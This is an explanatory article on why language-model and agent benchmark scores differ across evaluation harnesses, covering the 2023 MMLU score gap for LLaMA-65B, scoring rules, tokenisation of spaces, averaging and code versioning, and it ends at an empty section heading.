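# Making AI agent scores comparable: lessons from language-model evaluation harnesses

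## What an evaluation harness does, and what agents add to it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for judging whether a system has done each one correctly. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. People use these scores to rank models, to decide whether a model is fit for deployment and to argue about regulation. All of these uses depend on scores from the same benchmark being comparable, but often they are not. In 2023, one language model (a program trained to predict text, of the kind behind ChatGPT) received scores up to 15 percentage points apart on a single test, depending on which software ran the test.

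Such gaps can arise because a benchmark consists mostly of data, and someone still has to write the code that turns each task into text, sends it to a model, reads the reply and grades it. One version of that code, with its settings, is an *implementation* of the benchmark. An *evaluation harness* is software that gathers implementations of many benchmarks and handles the work they share: loading the tasks, running the model, grading the results and recording them.

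Researchers built the best-known evaluation harnesses for models that answer one question at a time. Much testing now evaluates *agents*, systems in which a model works through a long task by running commands, editing files and reading the results. An agent's score depends on everything that affects a question-answering score, and on many other factors.

### One question, from dataset to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, created by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Each question has four options and one right answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets, examined one of these questions in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023). The question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer, option A, is that the crisis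 damaged support for American-style capitalism.

The evaluation harness first turns the dataset entry into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. A typical template starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, then gives the question and its four lettered options, and ends with "Answer:" so that the natural continuation is a letter. The harness usually puts a few other questions with their answers before this. These *few-shot examples*, typically five in MMLU evaluations, show the form of the expected reply. Without them, a model trained only to continue text may continue with almost anything.

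The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Answer:" it might put 50% on "A", 20% on "C" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. An evaluator can turn these probabilities into a mark in two ways.

In *log-likelihood scoring* the evaluation harness already has the possible answers and checks which of them the model finds most probable. The simplest version compares the four letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Another version compares the full text of the options. An option *a* made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ then has, after a prompt *x*, the log-probability

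$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Harnesses add the logarithms of the token probabilities because multiplying the probabilities of a long option would give a number too small for a computer to handle accurately. Each extra token can only lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens.

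In *generative scoring*, the software builds up the model's response by picking a token, appending it to the prompt and repeating this until a stopping point. It then extracts an answer from the text and compares it with the correct one. Generative and log-likelihood scoring can mark the same model differently on the same question. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that ranks the correct letter highest of the four answer options, but whose most probable next token is "Zygote". This model gets the point under log-likelihood scoring but not under generative scoring.

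Both results are valid. The first method in effect limits the model to four letters, which, as Hugging Face remarks, may help weaker models too much. The second also tests whether the model follows a format. Evaluators often have to use the second because log-likelihood scoring, the first method, needs probabilities that many commercial services do not reveal.

Multiple choice itself is a way around a harder problem. A correct answer in free text can take countless forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the very things under test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Restricting the answers to four letters makes grading mechanical, though it leaves plenty for two evaluators to do differently:

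- the wording of the prompt, down to the spaces, and whether it names the subject
- the number, choice and order of the few-shot examples
- what gets scored (letters, full options or generated text), and whether there is a correction for length
- for generated text, where the model has to stop and how the software finds the answer in it
- the software that runs the model, since two programs can produce slightly different output from the same model
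- the averaging: Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all MMLU questions, or first within each of the 57 subjects, changes the score by several points

### Three projects

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, had released its lm-evaluation-harness by 2021. Its developers, Gao, Tow and colleagues, explain on the project's page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), that they originally wanted to compare results with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The software now includes more than 60 standard benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues, who are among its developers, say its role is to let users run any benchmark on any model. They take a position on how to run a benchmark, but not on which benchmarks matter. Every task comes with a default configuration, which users can change and then share as a file. The project is active, and version 0.4.13 came out on 31 August 2026.

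Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM because developers were testing their models on different things. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (November 2022), reports that two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, did not share a single dataset in their original papers. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the team's 16 core scenarios (a scenario is roughly a task in a given domain and language). HELM raised this to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. Where possible, it measured seven properties, including accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and toxicity. Including more specialised tests, the suite had 42 scenarios.

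So HELM prescribes what to test, while lm-evaluation-harness leaves that open. The contrast is not absolute, because HELM is also the name of the software underneath the original suite, and that software can run other suites. A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues used it for a smaller suite, *HELM Lite*, and dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since 1 June 2026, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but add no new software features or leaderboard evaluations.

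The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking that Hugging Face describes as "just a wrapper" around lm-evaluation-harness. The company ran models through EleutherAI's software on spare computing capacity, then stored and displayed the results. It started the leaderboard in 2023 after one of its teams found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024). The leaderboard therefore gave every model the same questions in the same order, using one fixed version of the software. A second edition with six harder benchmarks followed in June 2024.

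In March 2025 a Hugging Face employee posting as burtenshaw said the leaderboard was "retired". The company's evaluation team now lists it on its *OpenEvals* page as an archived project that had evaluated over 11,000 models. Hugging Face has since moved to a decentralised system called Community Evals, in which each benchmark dataset can host its own leaderboard and collect scores from the models' pages (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026).

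### Two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" has a second meaning in writing about agents, which can confuse readers who know it from these projects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines both meanings in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). An evaluation harness runs tests from start to finish, while an "agent harness (or scaffold)" is the software that enables a model to act as an agent.

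Others make finer distinctions. In *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. Hugging Face also concedes that, for products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. Many research papers from 2026 use the word in this broader sense too.

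From here on, *scaffold* means all the software that turns a model into an agent: prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. An agent is a model together with a scaffold. *Evaluation harness* keeps its older meaning.

### One agent task, from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of work in a computer's command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source code. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer environment), tests that check whether the job is done, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. An evaluation harness called Harbor runs the tasks. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the benchmark's makers kept its scaffold, Terminus 2, minimal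 to provide a neutral basis for comparing models.

Once the container is running, the agent goes round a loop:

1. The scaffold builds the context, meaning the text that the model will see. A model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to supply the instruction, the available actions and a record of earlier steps every time. If the record has grown too long, the scaffold must shorten it somehow.
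2. The model proposes an action. Terminus 2 asks for a structured reply with an analysis, a plan, a list of commands and a field for declaring the task complete.
3. The scaffold carries the proposal out, if it can. Terminus 2 types the model's keystrokes into a terminal and waits for a stated number of seconds.
4. The environment responds. Files change, a program compiles or fails, and the scaffold captures the output for the next round.
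5. The scaffold checks whether to stop, because the model has declared itself finished or because time, tokens or steps have run out. Otherwise the loop starts again.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put the loop into symbols in *When Agents Fail* (2026). Slightly simplified, step *t* looks like this:

$$c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t).$$

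The scaffold builds the context $c_t$ from the goal *g*, the observations so far and its stored notes $\mu_t$. The model *M* produces a proposal $y_t$. The scaffold turns this proposal into an executed action $a_t$, and the environment moves from state $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$ according to its rules *T*. The proposal and the action have separate symbols because they can differ. For example, a scaffold may block a command, fail to parse it or prompt the model to try again.

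The model appears in only one of the three expressions. On an MMLU question, the evaluator fixes the context once and the model can't change it. In an agent evaluation, the scaffold rebuilds the context at every step from the results of earlier actions. A small difference in how two scaffolds trim a long error message can therefore lead the same model to take different actions and, an hour later, to have different files on disk.

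When the loop ends, the *grader* decides whether the agent succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, the grader is the task's test suite, which inspects the state of the container. That state is separate from the *trajectory*, the full record of the run. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and an agent's *pass@1* is the share of tasks it solves with one attempt each.

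Two papers from 2026 use the same benchmark family and the same evaluation harness but run their baselines very differently. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in an unmodified Terminus 2, solved 21 of 36 tasks (58.33%) in a development subset of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness*, whose title uses "harness" in the other sense, reports a baseline on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for a Qwen model running in Claude Code, averaged over three trials with a five-hour limit on each. Even if the second baseline had also used GPT-5.5, comparing the two scores would reveal very little about the model.

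The possible differences from the MMLU question mostly remain, since an agent also needs prompts and sampling settings. An agent task adds these:

- the version of the benchmark and the selection of tasks
- the scaffold and its version, which can change both scores and rankings
- the processors, memory, installed software and network access in the environment
- the limits on time, tokens and steps
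- the number of trials and the way of combining them
- the grader, and the treatment of runs that crash or time out

Scores depend on how evaluators treat broken runs, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues separate solving a task from finishing properly, because a run can end normally with the task unsolved, or crash after the agent has done enough to earn credit. An evaluator who grades whatever is in the container will count the crashed run as a success, while one who requires a clean finish will record a failure for the same model, scaffold and trajectory.

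## Why one model received several MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU score for LLaMA-65B was about 15 percentage points below the score in Meta's paper. Meta had released the LLaMA family of models that year, and this one had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leaderboard also put Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ahead of LLaMA-65B.

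In a forum thread called *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, some users blamed prompts that Meta had not disclosed, and one wondered whether the paper contained a bug or a lie. Hugging Face talked to people from both model teams and found that the scores came from different implementations of MMLU. Meta had adapted the code published by the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face then ran eight models through both implementations and a third from HELM.

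Although those models and the code are now obsolete, anyone with two conflicting scores can still check the same things in the same order: the prompts, the output the software takes from the model, the rule for scoring that output, and the averaging.

### Prompts

All three implementations put the same five example questions before each test question, though Hugging Face did not check whether these came in the same order. All three prompts ended with "Answer:". The rest of the template differed slightly:

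| | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the topic | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| Before the question | nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | nothing | nothing | "Choices:" |

A participant in the forum thread who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper posted Meta's format: the question, the lettered options and "Answer:", with a blank line between examples. The participant also described two factors that the template doesn't show. When a long question and the five examples before it exceeded the model's context length, Meta's code cut text from the beginning, so the score depended partly on that length. Repeated runs also gave slightly different results, possibly because of how graphics processors schedule their work.

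The wording probably mattered little here. The original code and HELM used different wording and marked answers differently, yet their scores for the eight models are never more than 2.4 points apart. Large effects from wording and marking could have cancelled out, but only if they did so for all eight models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, cites evidence that the topic line barely changes how models rank.

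Other prompt changes can greatly affect a model's ranking. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU under more than 20 variations and found that models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Yi-6B, normally third, dropped to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols or changed the scoring method. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never moved more than two places. The researchers suspect that some models had learned the benchmark's usual style during training, but they could not check because the training data is not public. All three 2023 prompts used the letters A to D, so the choice of answer symbols cannot explain the LLaMA gap.

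### Three ways to mark one answer

The next two checks go together, because the output that the software collects limits how it can mark it.

- The original code used log-likelihood scoring on the four letters.
- HELM used generative scoring, with the correct letter as the expected text. It still worked this way in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).
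- lm-evaluation-harness, as of January 2023, used log-likelihood scoring on the full answers.

Accounts differ on what the third method treats as the full answer. Hugging Face describes it as the letter followed by the option's text. A participant who spoke for lm-evaluation-harness in the forum thread described it as the text alone, so if the right option was "B. 4", the target was "4". Biderman and colleagues describe it the same way. In both versions, the software compared whole answers rather than single letters.

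An invented question, "Why does ice float on water?", shows how much the choice can matter. The correct answer is option A, "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense." Option C is "Ice is colder than water." After "Answer:", the model gives the token "Zygote" a probability of 0.40, "A" 0.25, "B" 0.15, "C" 0.12 and "D" 0.08. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, option A with its letter has 14 tokens and option C has 8. In this example, the log-probabilities of these tokens add up to -14.2 for A and -11.0 for C, and B and D are far behind on every measure.

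| Rule | What the software compares | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter (original code) | A 0.25, B 0.15, C 0.12, D 0.08 | A | right |
| Generated letter (HELM) | "Zygote" 0.40 against the correct "A" | "Zygote" | wrong |
| Full answer, plain sum | A -14.2, C -11.0 | C | wrong |
| Full answer, sum per token | A -1.01, C -1.38 | A | right |

Under the plain sum, option C is about 25 times as probable as option A, since $e^{3.2} \approx 24.5$. Option C scores higher because it is six tokens shorter. Its tokens are less probable on average, with a geometric mean of 0.25 compared with 0.36 for option A.

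Evaluators also disagreed about how to correct for length. Hugging Face describes division by the number of tokens, which OpenAI had used for most tasks when testing GPT-3. But EleutherAI's technical note *multiple choice normalization* explains that lm-evaluation-harness deliberately did not report that figure, because different models split text into tokens differently. It reported the plain sum, as acc, and the sum divided by the answer's length in bytes, as acc_norm. Imagine a second model that gives options A and C the same total probabilities, but whose tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) cuts option C into 11 pieces instead of 8. Option C now scores -1.00 per token and beats option A's -1.01, so the two models get different marks despite their identical probabilities. Option A is 55 bytes long and option C is 28, so they score -0.26 and -0.39 per byte, and option A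 wins with either tokeniser.

Gu and colleagues disagree, arguing that the correction only has to rank the options of one question for one model, whose tokeniser stays the same throughout. This does not really answer EleutherAI's concern, which was about comparing models. Their better objection is that counting characters favours "yes" on a yes-or-no question merely because it has one more letter than "no". They also found that the two corrections give similar results when the answers are fairly long or similar in length.

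A further correction subtracts the log-probability that the same option has after "Answer:" alone, without the question. It helps with options such as "Whirlpool bath", which is a less likely phrase than "Bathtub" regardless of the question. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 on a few benchmarks. According to the EleutherAI note, OpenAI gave no reason for picking those benchmarks except that scores went up.

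### The scores

Hugging Face obtained these scores, as shares of questions answered correctly:

| Model | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
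| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 6.6 points in HELM and by 7.8 in the original code, but loses to it by 3.9 points in lm-evaluation-harness. LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B also swap ranks. On this evidence, the set-up affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. In the forum thread, one participant had argued that the absolute numbers hardly mattered because every model got the same prompt, so their relative quality would still show. The participant who spoke for lm-evaluation-harness agreed that the set-up shouldn't matter, and said it would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks" if it did.

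The spread of the scores also changed. The best and worst models are 38 points apart in HELM and in the original code, but only 19 points apart in lm-evaluation-harness, where strong models scored lower and the weakest scored higher. A leaderboard that uses the lm-evaluation-harness scores therefore makes the models look more alike.

Across the table's eight models, the average score is 0.426 for HELM, 0.423 for the original code and 0.402 for lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average, on the grounds that it brings out the most ability, and thought this would be the original code. HELM is actually ahead, but its lead of 0.003 is too small to settle the choice, and adding another model could reverse it.

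Implementations that used the same approach could also produce different scores. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users discussed a fourth implementation, by a developer called Yao, which scored generated text as HELM did. It gave LLaMA-65B about 63%, in line with HELM, but gave Falcon-40B only 49%, compared with 57.1% from HELM. A member of the leaderboard team dismissed Yao's code as incorrect with respect to the original because it did not use the log-likelihoods of the choices, although HELM's code did not use them either.

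### A fault in the handling of spaces

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with lm-evaluation-harness than with the original MMLU code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3 points lower. Part of this difference came from a separate fault that affected LLaMA models.

Most tokenisers treat a letter with a space in front of it as a different token from the same letter without one. In Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. To score an answer by log-likelihood, the software joins it to the prompt. According to Biderman and colleagues, tokenising the two parts separately before joining them can produce a sequence that the model rarely saw in training, because training text was tokenised whole. The model then gives a correct answer too little probability. As a safeguard, lm-evaluation-harness moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

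A user in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* traced the LLaMA problem to the way the older code encoded prompt and answer. According to this user, newer code raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and brought LLaMA-65B to 63.7%, consistent with Meta's paper. Another user pointed out that the code had changed in two ways. Besides the change to the encoding, EleutherAI's contributors had rewritten the MMLU task to match the original implementation. It is therefore unclear from the 63.7% figure how much of the 15 points came from the marking rule and how much from the encoding of the spaces.

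ARC gives a cleaner estimate because the rewrite of the MMLU task did not affect it. ARC is a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI, divided into an Easy and a Challenge part. In *Score gap in arc challenge*, wonhosong, a developer of a LLaMA-based model, reported a score of 58.3% on the leaderboard and 65.19% in a local run with a known version of the code. Another user had found gaps of 6 to 7 points for two more LLaMA-based models. The leaderboard team replied that LLaMA models handle whitespace tokens differently, that the earlier software had put them at a disadvantage, and that the team was re-running them all. A team member still had to ask whether the 65.19% included the correction for length, because the new run had produced 62.0% without it and 64.9% with it.

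Evaluators still disagreed about spaces two years later. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of scoring the letter after "Answer:" in 15 models, with the space either in the letter's token or in the prompt. On MMLU, the choice changed scores by at most 2.5 points, but that was enough to change which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, while Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter's token. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, Qwen scored over 11 points higher with the space in the letter's token. When Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested this way, reasoned step by step before answering, the effect on accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

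### Averaging

Two evaluators can agree on every single mark and still publish different scores, because MMLU's 57 subjects differ in size. The smallest have about 100 questions, and there are 14,042 in all. If subject *s* has $n_s$ questions and the model gets a share $p_s$ of them right, the two usual averages are

$$\text{over questions: } \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{14042}\, p_s \qquad\qquad \text{over subjects: } \frac{1}{57}\sum_{s} p_s.$$

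The average over questions and the average over subjects differ only if the model does systematically better or worse on the large subjects. Suppose one subject has 1,500 questions and the model scores 20 points lower on it than on each of the others. That subject makes up 10.7% of the average over questions but only 1.8% of the average over subjects, so the average over questions is about 1.8 points lower.

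The original script averages over questions, which Biderman and colleagues call the correct method. Gu and colleagues averaged over subjects, as Meta did for Llama 3, because this better reflects the range of fields. Biderman and colleagues report that the choice changes scores by several points, while Gu and colleagues found that it generally makes little difference. Both can be right, since the size of the effect depends on the model. Averaging could not have produced a gap of 15 points on either account.

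Two users could not reproduce the leaderboard's scores. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) had averaged the subject scores and got a different number from the leaderboard's. The leaderboard's team confirmed that it computed its own average after lm-evaluation-harness had finished, but said this was just the mean of the subject scores. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, win7785 asked which version of the code the leaderboard used, ran LLaMA-7B through it and got 0.356, where the leaderboard had shown 0.383. The team answered that it was still investigating a small discrepancy for LLaMA models.

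### Why weak models scored near chance

Guessing among four options gives a score of about 0.25. GPT-NeoX-20B, Falcon-7B and RedPajama-INCITE-7B scored barely higher than that in HELM and the original code, but all three scored at least 0.33 in lm-evaluation-harness. Evidently, they could identify some of the correct answers but could not give them as letters.

A model that answers with a letter has to work out which option is right and connect that option with its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second skill multiple choice symbol binding. In their example, GPT-3 chose "A" when option A was pizza, and chose "A" again when they reversed the options so that A was French beans.

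To measure how reliably a model links letters to options, they asked it the same question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and recorded how often it picked its most frequent answer. A model that links them reliably scores 100%, even if its answer is wrong, while one that can't scores around 25%. GPT-2 was close to 25%. GPT-3 did about half as well as Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. They suggest that code helps because programs constantly use short labels to stand for other things.

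Symbol binding also determined which format gave a model the higher score. Robinson and colleagues tested both formats on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and up to 57.4% when they scored the text of each answer. Codex scored 83.0% with letters and at most 65.6% with the text.

Gu and colleagues observed a model acquiring the skill when they tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU at successive points in its training. When scored on answer letters, the model stayed at chance until it had seen around 400 billion tokens. Its scores based on the text of the answers had begun to improve long before that. Later in training, the text scores levelled off and the letter scores overtook them.

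Scoring the text of the answers suits a weak model because it is closer to the text prediction that the model was trained on. Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish two versions. In *hybrid* scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the software then scores the text of each, which is roughly what lm-evaluation-harness did in January 2023. In *cloze* scoring, the prompt contains only the question, so the model never sees the options side by side. Cloze scoring can raise a weak model's score much further. When Gu and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, its score rose from 28.0% with letters to 42.1% with cloze scoring on MMLU, and from 25.3% to 80.6% on ARC-Easy.

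### What a low score shows about a model

Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, using two formats for each benchmark and no few-shot examples. The figures are percentages, with 95% margins of error of up to 2.9 points for ARC-Challenge and 0.8 for MMLU.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
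| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

Which format is easier depends on the model. With letters, Mistral-7B gains 22 points on ARC-Challenge and Falcon-7B loses 14, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 46. On ARC-Easy, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format, which suggests a fair grasp of school science, but 26.5% with letters, which suggests none.

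The researchers read GPT-NeoX-20B's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the task and the answer format. They then asked what would have happened if letters had been the standard format when GPT-3 came out. EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own text collection. If every score had been at chance, its researchers might well have decided that the Pile was worthless and spent months looking for a fault in it.

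A score near chance is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, unless the model also fails in a format it can handle. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be unable to use the answer letters, or the scoring software may put a space in the wrong place. Reading a sample of the outputs, as Biderman and colleagues did, is often the quickest way to distinguish these cases.

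Strong models can get misleadingly low scores too. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters but 69.0% in the cloze format, according to Gu and colleagues. In the cloze format, the model isn't shown the options, so it can't compare them or sensibly handle "none of the above". Robinson and colleagues add that cloze scoring conflates how likely a text is with how likely it is to be the answer. For example, a model asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth* may give the right one a low probability only because its wording is archaic.

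Published scores rarely made the format clear. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt ("25-shot"), while the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% with the same number of examples. Gu and colleagues found that Meta had used answer letters and the leaderboard had used the cloze format. On the leaderboard, Llama-3-8B scored barely higher than the older Llama-2-13B, which had 59.4%, but in Meta's figures it was 11 points ahead.

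Their solution is to test every model in both formats and keep the better score. This gives weak models a fair chance, but a table may then contain cloze scores for some models and letter scores for others, so they mark each letter score with a symbol. The better score is useful to someone who wants to know what a model has learned, for example to decide whether to keep training it. A developer whose product needs a model to pick a labelled option needs the letter score instead, which for GPT-NeoX-20B is 26.5% on ARC-Easy.

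## How shared harnesses made scores comparable, and where they failed

Hugging Face responded to the MMLU dispute by continuing to use lm-evaluation-harness, with corrections, and re-running the models on its leaderboard. Using the same software removes many accidental differences between scores, but not all, and any mistake in the software affects everyone's results.

### One default configuration per task

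In lm-evaluation-harness, a task is usually a short configuration file that names the dataset, gives templates for the question and answer options, and lists the metrics. Two people who run the file unchanged send the same prompts and score the replies the same way. This prevents confusion like that over ARC-Challenge, where "25-shot" meant cloze scoring on the leaderboard and answer letters in Meta's figures. According to Biderman and colleagues, the software takes few-shot examples from a dedicated set if there is one, otherwise from the training data, then from the validation data, and only as a last resort from other test questions.

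Users can easily override the defaults. Biderman and colleagues needed to edit only two lines to switch ARC and MMLU between formats. EleutherAI's current guide for contributors, *Your First Task*, describes how to change the format at run time without editing the file, by adding a suffix to the task's name, as in `my_task@mcqa` or `my_task@generate`. Easy overrides are useful for experiments, but they mean that "evaluated with lm-evaluation-harness" does not identify a set-up, so anyone who publishes a score has to say what they changed.

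A default prompt is also only one of many reasonable choices. The BigScience workshop, a large research collaboration, added many prompt templates per task to its own copy of the software, and most of its papers reported how scores varied across them. This shows whether a model's lead holds when the wording changes, but it requires running each task many times. Biderman and colleagues say the practice has not caught on. They also warn that a confidence interval does not replace it, because the interval reflects the limited number of questions and not the choice of prompt.

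### Whose settings become the default

Benchmarks often exist in several versions, so someone has to decide which one to adopt. The project page of lm-evaluation-harness publishes an order of priority:

1. the procedure that people who train language models widely agree on
2. a clear and unambiguous official implementation
3. the procedure that people who evaluate language models widely agree on
4. the option that the software's developers prefer among the common ones, again favouring those in papers by model trainers

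The developers call these guidelines and allow exceptions in special circumstances. The benchmark's own code comes second because, according to the project page, people will compare scores from different papers however often they are told not to, and the comparison does less harm if everyone used the same procedure.

Another argument for the order is that many benchmarks have no official code that suits a modern language model. ARC and HellaSwag, for example, were not designed for models that answer from a prompt and had to be adapted later. Biderman and colleagues note that, among a selection of well-known benchmarks, only MMLU and MATH are still run as their original papers describe. The order also helps with closed models. Nobody outside Google could run its PaLM model, so Meta had to copy PaLM's published scores into the LLaMA paper. A harness that follows the trainers' procedure at least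 produces a score to set beside the published one.

The objection to the first rule is that trainers have an interest in the result. Biderman and colleagues themselves describe published evaluations as advertisements, in a field where developers "grade their own homework". If trainers all adopted a format because it made their models look better, the rule would make that format the default.

Trainers also change their practice, sometimes within one company. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama-2-7B and found values from 43.2% to 53.7% in six sources. Two of those sources came from Meta. It reported 45.9% in its Llama 2 paper, using cloze scoring and no examples, and 53.7% for the same model on its later Llama 3 page, using answer letters and 25 examples.

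The order makes sense for software whose users mostly want to compare a new model with published results. Someone who can run all the candidate models has less reason to follow it and can choose the format that best matches the intended use.

### Version numbers and code revisions

Every task in lm-evaluation-harness has a version number, which appears next to the score. EleutherAI asks contributors to raise the version number with each breaking change and to add an entry to the task's change log. If two people get different MMLU scores, they can compare version numbers to see whether the task changed between their runs.

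The version number covers only the task, but changes elsewhere in the software can also move scores, as the fault in handling spaces did for LLaMA models. A full record therefore also needs the *commit hash*, a string of characters that identifies the exact state of all the code files. Hugging Face published the hash for its leaderboard and used that revision for every model.

Freezing the code keeps the scores on one leaderboard comparable with each other, but they gradually become less comparable with scores produced elsewhere. EleutherAI kept improving lm-evaluation-harness, and users with newer versions began to get different results from the leaderboard's. For the leaderboard's second edition in 2024, Hugging Face worked with EleutherAI to update the software, wrote separate configuration files for the leaderboard's tasks, and began writing automatic tests to detect any change in the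 tasks' results.

Even with the right revision, the user win7785 got a different MMLU score for LLaMA-7B. Gu and colleagues point out that the graphics processor and the number of questions it handles at once slightly affect the arithmetic, which can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. They found no easy way to avoid this.

Calculations that happen after the harness has finished are a less obvious source of trouble. The second edition of the leaderboard rescaled each score so that guessing earned 0 and perfection earned 100:

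$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{x - b}{1 - b},$$

where *x* is the share of correct answers and *b* the share that guessing would get. In schnell18's forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user took the leaderboard's own results file for Llama-2-7B and tried to recalculate the published figures.

| | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
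| Published | 25.19 | 10.35 | 1.21 | 2.24 | 3.76 | 9.57 |
| Recalculated | 18.48 | 10.35 | 1.33 | 1.84 | 3.76 | 18.61 |

Only two of the six figures matched, although this exercise involved no model, no prompts and no grading. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the results file contained two accuracies for it, one counted per prompt and one per instruction. Another user, Chahnwoo, guessed that the leaderboard averaged them, which gives exactly 25.19. Nobody in the thread noticed that the MMLU-Pro gap came from the value of *b*. The benchmark has ten options per question, so *b* should be 0.1, but schnell18's script used 0. With 0.1, the raw 18.61% becomes (0.1861 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 9.57. Nobody explained the small differences on MATH and GPQA.

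Another user ran the newest code on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct and could not match the output to the leaderboard's MATH score. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, the user asked for the exact revision and command. The output shows four examples per prompt, but Hugging Face's description of the test says five.

### HELM against the developers' figures

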